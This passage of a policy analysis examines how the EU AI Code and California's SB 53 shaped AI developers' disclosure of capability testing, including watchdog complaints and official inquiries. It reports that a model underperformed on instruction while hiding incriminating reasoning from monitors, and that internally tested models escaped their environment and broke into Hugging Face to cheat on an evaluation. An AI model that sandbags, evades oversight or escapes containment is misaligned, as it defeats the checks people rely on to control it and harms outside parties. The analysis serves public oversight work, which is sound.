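| Cost and token limits on CyberGym (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, in STREAM for biology and chemistry |
| Success rate by number of attempts on Cybench (Anthropic) | Only as part of how the developer scored the test | Yes, many attempts |
| Results on simulated networks (Anthropic) | Yes, with all other relevant results | Yes, specifically |
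| Highest score from any snapshot (Anthropic) | Partly, as scores across versions | No specific request |
| Safety margin for uncertainty in testing (Google) | Yes | No specific request |
| Safety report in the month of release (Google) | Yes, but privately | Yes, a timetable for reports |

The results on simulated networks are the best evidence that criticism led to fuller disclosure, because Stein-Perlman had singled out their omission three months earlier. However, Anthropic didn't credit him in that section and didn't address many of his other points. The Opus 4.5 card, published two months later, has no separate section on those networks.

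The cost and token limits match both lists, but neither explains why Anthropic reported them where it did, for a public hacking benchmark. If STREAM had prompted the change, the biology section should have gained the most, but its description of elicitation hardly changed. The Code applies to all severe risks, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic would favour the public benchmark over the private tests. Anthropic's own account fits better. The company wrote that it had worked on skills useful to defenders and expanded its tests to measure them, and that the $2 cap was the one the public benchmark used. A company that wants to claim a leaderboard record has to state the test conditions, and Anthropic's October 2024 card had followed the same pattern.

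Neither Anthropic nor Google cited the Code where a reader would expect it. Anthropic described its weapons and AI research tests as "mandated by our Responsible Scaling Policy", and used nearly the same words for Opus 4.5. The Code's name doesn't appear in the Sonnet 4.5 card's introduction or its sections on hacking and severe risks. It is also missing from the Gemini 3 Pro card, and from the account of risk assessment and weapons tests in Google's separate report.

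Google's wording nevertheless suggests that its staff had the Code in mind. Google reported checking whether outside tests had "identified any deficiencies in our systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's legal term, and the rest of the phrase closely follows the Code. Google DeepMind also wrote that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations, as the Code requires. Its September 2025 framework added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code tells every signatory to assess. These fairly distinctive matches are good evidence that the Code shaped how Google organises its risk assessment. Only the safety margin has much to do with elicitation, and Google didn't say how large it was.

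The Code's most distinctive elicitation requirements do not appear in these public documents. Neither the Sonnet 4.5 card's sections on hacking and severe risks nor the Gemini 3 Pro card includes random samples of transcripts from each test or a statement that testers had 20 business days. Both companies may have given this information to the AI Office, as the Code requires.

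## What SB 53 requires, and system cards before and after January 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes almost the opposite approach to the EU's. It requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but sets no standard for elicitation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a working group for recommendations. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed principles based on "trust but verify", and SB 53's sponsors set out to put them into law.

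### A duty to publish summaries

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's full text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control.

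Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they approach ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous abilities, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using their models internally. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

They also have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include some basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of

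- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework,
- the results,
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and
- other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a company could leave out sensitive details without telling anyone. But a developer only has to explain removing information it had written down, so if its summary never included the token limit, it has no redaction to explain.

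The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer that makes such a statement, fails to publish a compliant document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The required contents include none of the eight items on the elicitation checklist. The word "elicit" occurs only in the definitions of a critical safety incident, which exclude deception by a model during a test designed to elicit it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as prescribing no "particular standards for these disclosures". In the law's opening findings, however, legislators called for "mandatory, standardized,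 and objective reporting". The law encourages developers to match industry best practice but doesn't require it.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to the committee, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also made developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally confidential. Developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Losing the audits probably mattered most for elicitation, because an auditor could have compared a developer's testing with the promises in its framework.

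### Turning a promise into an obligation

SB 53 can still make elicitation enforceable, because large developers have to follow their own frameworks. METR found in 2024 that testing under such frameworks was meant to elicit a model's full capabilities. A company that fell short of such a promise used to risk bad publicity, and since January 2026 it has also risked a lawsuit. At least one watchdog has already alleged that a developer broke its framework.

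The Attorney General could easily prove a violation if a framework promised at least 30 attempts at every hacking challenge and the developer made only one. Real frameworks make vaguer promises, such as to match the resources of likely attackers without specifying those resources, and the Attorney General would have to show that the testing fell short of an undefined standard.

The Attorney General would also have to find out what the testers did. The required summaries may not reveal it, though a whistleblower could. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

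All this gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague or to weaken them. The law lets them weaken a promise as long as they publish the change and a justification. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous limits. Those pledges didn't concern elicitation, but the changes to them show how readily developers revise their frameworks.

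The ban on misleading statements may work a little better. A court might find that a developer broke it by claiming "state-of-the-art elicitation" after a cursory test, or by reporting a low score without qualification when it knew that a few more attempts would have doubled the score. But the easiest protection is a general warning that scores are lower bounds, which several developers were already giving, and readers learn very little from it about how much higher the true figure might be.

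### Changes before the law took effect

Developers had 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and the date it took effect to adjust their cards. They could have started sooner, since a senator introduced the bill in January 2025. Anthropic publicly supported it, so its staff presumably knew what was in it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro both came out in November 2025, after the signing but before the law took effect. If the companies were already preparing for the law, comparing these cards with those from early 2026 would miss some of its effect.

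Google's card may be an example. Google DeepMind wrote that the card contained more "essential information" than previous ones, including details of the training dataset, distribution and intended uses. SB 53's list of basic facts includes intended uses but not the training dataset, so the law can't explain the whole change. Google said it added the details to help developers who build on the model.

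xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, matches the law's list more closely. Its passages headed "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions" cover three of the seven basic facts on that list in nearly the same words, so xAI very likely wrote them with the statute in mind. A legal list can therefore shape a card quite directly, but this one includes nothing about elicitation.

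### What the AI Safety Index found

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index has the best comparison of elicitation disclosure after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. One of the index's 37 indicators is how clearly a company explains its elicitation strategy. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

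Elicitation is one of six indicators under risk assessment. The experts graded risk assessment as a whole, and each could weight the indicators freely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledged that it couldn't verify what companies told it, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

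For elicitation, the evidence the institute gathered is more useful than the grades. The table sorts this evidence by the eight checklist items for the four companies with the most to report. "Not recorded" means the institute noted nothing for that item, though the company may have published something.

| Item | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
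|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Several snapshots, some helpful-only | Several checkpoints, one with fewer refusals | Deep Think mode, plus the ordinary mode for hacking | Released and helpful-only versions |
| Attempts | 10 per Cybench challenge, 5 per type of Firefox crash | Pass@12 from 16 runs on hacking challenges, 3 runs on CVE-Bench | Not recorded | Pass@1 to pass@30 on Cybench |
| Test-time compute | Extended thinking in most weapons tests but not in hacking tests | Limits of 50 or 100 million tokens in outside hacking tests | Deep Think mode | Context compaction for long hacking tasks |
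| Scaffolding and tools | Biology and search tools, and a modified Firefox test program | Command line with hacking tools, and a browser for biology | Command line and planning steps, and METR's scaffolding for AI research | Command line and Python |
| Prompting effort | Not recorded | Type of prompt on CVE-Bench | Multi-turn questions about weapons | Not recorded |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only training | Reduced refusals | Not recorded | Helpful-only training |
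| Refusals and bugs | Transcripts checked for cheating in AI research tests | Not recorded | Automated checks for sandbagging, and some transcripts read | Refusals measured in hacking tests |
| Gap to a determined user | Not recorded | Some scores described as lower bounds | Not recorded | Some weapons scores described as lower bounds |

The institute recorded no cases of a company fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself, which Redwood Research considers one of the two main remedies for sandbagging. It also recorded no estimates of how much more a determined user could get out of a model.

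It also listed the rules relevant to each indicator, citing the EU Code, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois for dangerous-capability tests, but only the EU Code for elicitation.

### Compared with each developer's earlier cards

OpenAI's main hacking metric for GPT-5.5 was pass@12 from 16 runs, the same metric it had used for o3 in April 2025, before the EU duties or SB 53 applied. GPT-5.5 had saturated those challenges, so the number of attempts no longer mattered much there. It mattered more in the newer tests, where OpenAI ran each CVE-Bench challenge three times and each of 15 simulated network attacks 16 times. CVE-Bench challenges ask a model to exploit a known type of web vulnerability.

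Knowing the number of runs lets a reader work out how much a failure proves. If a model fails all n independent runs, the highest success rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails a challenge in all 16 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 17%. If it fails in all of three runs, the bound is about 63%, so it might still be able to solve the challenge more often than not. A reader couldn't distinguish these cases without knowing the number of runs.

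Google changed even less when the law took effect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February, and the only elicitation detail the Future of Life Institute took from it was the use of Deep Think mode. The rest of Google's entry came from the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, to which the card referred readers. That report describes Google's scaffolding for hacking tests, in which the model had to plan in stages, and its use of METR's scaffolding for RE-Bench. Google ran five of the seven RE-Bench tasks and left out the other two because they needed internet access. Although these details appear in the entry for a 2026 model, Google published them before SB 53 took effect.

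Anthropic's entry, like its earlier one, credits the company with varying test-time compute, but the examples are different. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the November 2025 version of the same table, cites flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in biology from Claude Sonnet 4.5's card. The newer entry, on Opus 4.7, lists ten trials per Cybench challenge, extended thinking in most weapons tests and more detail on tools.

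Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Opus 4.7 without extended thinking and at the default effort setting, although the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. These settings hardly matter for Cybench, where the model succeeded 96% of the time in a single attempt. They could matter for the Firefox tests, where it had five tries at each of 50 kinds of crash and did much worse than Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also experimented with training Opus 4.7 to be worse at hacking, so a low score could reflect that training, the settings or a real lack of skill.

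Even specialists can lose track of such details. The institute recorded Anthropic's Cybench metric as pass@1 with ten trials per challenge in one table and as pass@10 in another. At a score of 96%, the two metrics differ little, but for a model with a low success rate they could differ greatly.

The institute praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in its tests of AI research ability and scheming. But to decide whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the relevant threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic relied on the trend in its models' general capabilities and the judgment of the official responsible for the policy, rather than on its AI research tasks. This continued a shift that began with Opus 4.5. Better elicitation on the AI research tasks wouldn't have changed the decision, at least formally.

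Trials with human participants, which measure what people can get a model to help them do, became rarer at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic ran two such biology trials for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI hadn't reported a randomised trial since GPT-5. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the assessments they do under their frameworks, so a developer whose framework doesn't promise a trial can skip one and still comply.

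Meta's disclosure changed the most. In 2025 it said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking risks but did not share the results. For Muse Spark it published a report with more than 50 pages on its tests for severe risks. The report gave Cybench scores for one to 30 attempts, and Meta let the model submit up to 100 answers per challenge. Meta ran sensitive weapons tests on an isolated computer cluster without outside tools, so it described the results as lower bounds.

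Meta's published test results are the most promising evidence that SB 53 had an effect, since Meta had refused to sign the EU Code but still had to prepare for California's law. Staying silent about test results would have been much riskier in 2026 than in 2025. But SB 53 requires only summaries, and Meta went well beyond that, so the law may explain why Meta published results but not why it gave so much detail.

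For xAI, the institute recorded only the use of versions without safeguards. It assessed the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, so this entry doesn't show what xAI did after the law took effect. The institute found nothing on elicitation from the four companies that failed. One of them, Mistral, had signed the whole EU Code, which doesn't require signatories to publish such details.

### More thinking is not always better

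Two disclosures from 2026 suggest that testers don't always get a model's best performance by letting it think for as long as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's hacking tests in Deep Think mode than without it, according to the Future of Life Institute. In June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it. Anthropic had originally reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "max effort", but the model had done best at a lower setting, "high effort".

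A developer that tests only at the highest-compute setting may therefore under-elicit its model while appearing thorough. Google avoided this by testing both modes. These cases show why results under alternative conditions, which critics and the Code's drafters had asked for, are more useful than a statement that the developer used the maximum setting.

### The newest cards and their companion documents

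By autumn 2026, readers often needed more than one document. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic's September system card is over 200 pages long, which by then was normal for the company. It also refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August and notes that such reports are now frequent. According to *The Claude Fable*, InstantWiki's machine-generated summary of Anthropic's documents, Risk Reports cover all the company's active models, while each system card explains how a new model changes the earlier analysis. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has its own system card.

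This arrangement avoids repetition, but it can make elicitation harder to follow. If a risk conclusion in one document depends on a test in another, the reader has to check that both apply to the same model version and settings.

OpenAI also split its disclosures between two documents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it described its assessment of the model's hacking abilities in *Path to Astra* and promised more detail in the system card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

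As with biological risks in 2025, that conclusion depends little on thorough elicitation. Elicitation still matters for the abilities that OpenAI considers less advanced, so one of the card's findings is worrying. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra kept incriminating thoughts out of it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

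OpenAI stressed that the tests were adversarial and that Astra was generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, a developer that relies on such monitoring to rule out sandbagging now has less reason to trust a low score. SB 53 did not specifically require OpenAI to publish these results.

OpenAI has kept revising the card. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because the original tests had been misconfigured. The same kind of mistake could lower a hacking score, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk, and a public log of corrections lets readers see when one has happened.

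Google made the most visible structural change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a general section headed "Elicitation" and further sections with the same heading under hacking and harmful manipulation. The general section and the one on hacking each take up about a page. Under weapons risks, Google included a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Google's February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had mostly sent readers back to an older report for such matters. (Argon is no longer Google's newest model. As Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced, Google released another version of Gemini 4 on 10 November.)

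The timing suggests that California's law wasn't the trigger, since Google published a model card without such sections in February, after the law took effect. The report's title suggests the influence of the EU Code, whose chapter requiring a description of elicitation is called "Safety and Security", whereas SB 53 calls the document it requires a transparency report. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, two months before the report. But Google may have wanted a single report that would serve everyone, and critics had also been asking for fuller descriptions of elicitation.

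### Where companies acknowledge the rules

Anthropic has come closest to acknowledging the new legal duties in its cards. Its Opus 5.5 card names the Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the older Responsible Scaling Policy, which doesn't cover every risk that SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute noted that no decision under that policy applied to Opus 4.7's hacking abilities, whereas SB 53 explicitly includes cyberattacks. A second framework could fill that gap. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

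Having two frameworks makes it harder to tell which promises are legally enforceable. A company might treat only the newer document as its legal framework and argue that the more detailed commitments in the older one are voluntary. That would matter for elicitation if the detailed testing promises were in the older document.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra refers to the Preparedness Framework but not to SB 53. The full card attributes new controls on internal use partly to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and partly to the requirements of the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 covers the same subject, since it requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, but OpenAI's account points to the incident as the immediate cause.

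Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and version 3.1 the following April. The company says on its *Frontier Safety* page that safety reports contain full results and model cards summarise them. SB 53 requires only a summary, so the model card could probably satisfy the law without the safety report.

### New evidence or existing practice

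The best argument that SB 53 mostly made existing practice compulsory is in the law's own findings, which state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as best practice. The only problem they identify is that reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. The evidence on elicitation is consistent with this, since OpenAI kept the same main hacking metric, Google relied on a report from the previous year, and Anthropic continued along much the same lines as before. The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth".

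Making an existing practice compulsory can still be valuable. A large developer must now publish the report before or when it makes a covered model available for others to use, so Google could no longer legally release such a model weeks before its card, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation probably wouldn't cover a public release. OpenAI refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it had better models. The law defines a frontier model by training computation, so that reason wouldn't exempt any new model above the threshold.

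Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 helps governments with a dilemma. Acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies some means of checking. Later policies can then draw on that evidence.

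For elicitation, the argument is only as strong as the evidence companies disclose, and a bare score is weak evidence. The information the state receives privately isn't designed to fill this gap either, since it mainly concerns safety incidents and the risks of internal use. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step, treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question, and think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some of the contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the answer, including one now at Anthropic and one at the California office that receives the incident reports.

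SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law requires the independent audits that California dropped. According to the Future of Life Institute, from 2028 large developers there will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their framework obligations. The auditor will see unredacted versions of the documents developers publish under the law, along with other material reasonably necessary for the audit. If a framework promises thorough elicitation, the auditor could ask to see the test logs.

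## Watchdog complaints and official inquiries in 2026

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders mostly have to check developers' promises against what the developers publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, checked OpenAI this way twice in 2026 and each time alleged that the company had broken SB 53. Regulators in Brussels and California also began asking questions. Very little of this concerned elicitation, although OpenAI's defence in the first case depended on how well it had tested its model.

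### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards the framework required at that level.

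The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. For High hacking ability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) during "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the risks column, OpenAI says that a model able to bypass its security could undermine its other safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

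The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy, so OpenAI believed the safeguards were not required and was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

The critics' reading fits the text better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since nobody needs a safeguard against a risk that can't arise, but it makes the line about misalignment nearly redundant. Under long-range autonomy, the framework already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. If the hacking row applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would also be odd that the rows for biological weapons and AI research don't have the same line. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy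 group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's own account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites two other commentators who agreed.

The complaint can't have prompted OpenAI's explanation, which was already in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording could give the wrong impression. SB 53 may have prompted the explanation by giving OpenAI a new motive to explain an apparent departure from its framework. OpenAI also admitted a weakness that outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. Its monitoring of internal use wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report, because it ran after the fact and couldn't prevent harm.

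OpenAI's defence depends on whether its testing under-elicited the model. If better testing would have revealed long-range autonomy, the framework required the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability. It relied on its experts' judgment and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It let the model summarise its earlier work so that it could keep working for longer, but its discussion of long-range autonomy gives no scores, number of attempts or token limits.

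Outside evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage hacking scenarios and consistently lost track of the task between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after 50 million tokens or more and tens of hours of work. Irregular's result is weaker evidence if its budgets were much smaller than that. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

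OpenAI treated uncertainty differently for the two abilities. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out. Its tests for long-range autonomy were weaker, so it could hardly rule out a high level of autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as reassurance.

Rules like this one give developers a reason to conclude that a dangerous ability is missing. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion under the policy's earlier versions. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Still, a developer that prefers a low score has less incentive to elicit its model's abilities well.

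### An elicitation promise that the complaint left alone

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises tests meant to approximate what a likely attacker could elicit from a model. The tests use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolding, and a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". A critic could check parts of this promise against the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

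On one test of biological knowledge, the model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time, which is arguably more than negligible. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 30% of the time, and OpenAI wrote that this explained an apparent dip in that model's score. CVE-Bench uses open-source web applications. OpenAI withheld their source code from GPT-5.3-Codex, although a real attacker could download it.

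The two shortfalls probably did not affect OpenAI's conclusions. The company counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench even without the source code. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in both areas, so critics had little to gain by pursuing the point. But these details were as easy to find as the missing safeguards, and neither Nolan nor Gallagher mentions them when describing the complaint.

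The Midas Project's dispute with Google concerned elicitation more directly. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, its high-compute mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety tests, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

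A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had the model for seven days before Google published an assessment of it. The inference is plausible, but the benchmark scores don't prove it, because they compare a high-compute mode with the ordinary model, and the extra computation could account for some of the jump. The dispute was about which version Google had tested and with how much test-time compute, the first and third items on the checklist. The new card did cover Deep Think mode, though Google is unlikely to have run those tests within a week in response to a watchdog's request.

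### Missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators that serves as its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote that it would estimate risks using tiers from 1 to 3.

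On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's second complaint. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit legal requirements.

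OpenAI's promise was weaker than the complaint suggests. The company said it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory, and it also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but did not expressly promise to publish a model's tier. The framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples, although Forlini writes that each tier comes with its own mitigations.

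OpenAI could also have assigned tiers in the Model Reports it sends to the AI Office. That defence would be awkward in California, because SB 53 requires the summary of results to be public.

For hacking, readers lose little from the omission. OpenAI's description of Tier 3 nearly repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical", so readers can infer the tier from Astra's Critical rating. They can't do this for loss of control, because the framework has no such category. OpenAI devoted about fifty pages of the Astra card to relevant evidence about the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it, but didn't say which tier that evidence supported.

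A loss-of-control tier would also help readers judge how far to trust a low score. OpenAI's example of Tier 1 includes a model that may subtly underperform when told to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Astra can underperform unnoticed when told to, which might suggest Tier 2, though OpenAI thought this risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The tier question is the only part of the September complaint that concerns elicitation.

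OpenAI issued no correction in the weeks around the complaint. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, found the framework's substance unchanged on 10 September. OpenAI's two revisions to the Astra card that month concerned other matters.

The new framework may also have made OpenAI's elicitation promises harder to enforce. It keeps the lower-bound warning and commits OpenAI to "state-of-the-art evaluations", but it omits the older document's promises about settings, refusals and scaffolding. However, OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, so a court might consider both. Gallagher similarly complains that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy. She warns that an auditor who checked Anthropic against such a thin document would probably find the company compliant, so even annual audits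 could miss weak elicitation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attorney general acted publicly on a different matter. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had apparently been looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

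Critics again cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" one that had reached the Critical threshold, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. The break-in was direct evidence of what the model could do, so they didn't need to ask how well OpenAI had elicited its capabilities. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. The incident and further testing explain that decision at least as well as the criticism does.

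SB 53 turned out not to cover the incident. The state said that it didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, so the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted two main changes:

- The law should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers should have to monitor them for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information.
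- Developers should have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

No other major developer had asked for changes to the law. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to imagine how burdensome regulation might have held back its aerospace industry during the Space Race. The incident seems to have changed the company's position after two years of argument had failed to. But neither proposal would require a developer to publish how it elicited a model.

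Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena seeks details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta said developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development".

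He was worried that a test might cause harm, not that it might understate what a model can do. But because the models escaped during testing, investigators could obtain records of how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The broader monitoring could also cover the Midas Project's complaints. In February, the office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating the first one.

Duball also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact with Redwood Research and METR for reviews of the incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they share with evaluators. Evaluators with inside access are among the few outsiders who can tell whether a developer elicited its model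 properly.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the requests from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but it now seemed to expect companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied in some other way.

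Providers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Evaluation was therefore within the scope of the requests, but it is unclear whether the AI Office asked only if a company had tested its model or also asked about elicitation, such as how many attempts and tokens the model got. If it did ask about elicitation, the effect would first appear in the companies' private answers. A system card published that autumn could be fuller because of the requests without any sign of the connection.

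The AI Office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowing, which could matter more for elicitation than anything the Midas Project has done so far. If an outside researcher gets a much higher score from a model than its developer did, a newspaper can only report the discrepancy. The AI Office should already have the developer's description of its elicitation, so it could look for the reason.

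### Where each case stands

Regulation and public criticism can work together. If a law makes a developer's promise binding and a critic notices that the developer hasn't kept it, a regulator may act, and the developer may change what it does. The cases have reached different stages of this process.

| Case | Binding promise | Gap | Official action | Change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
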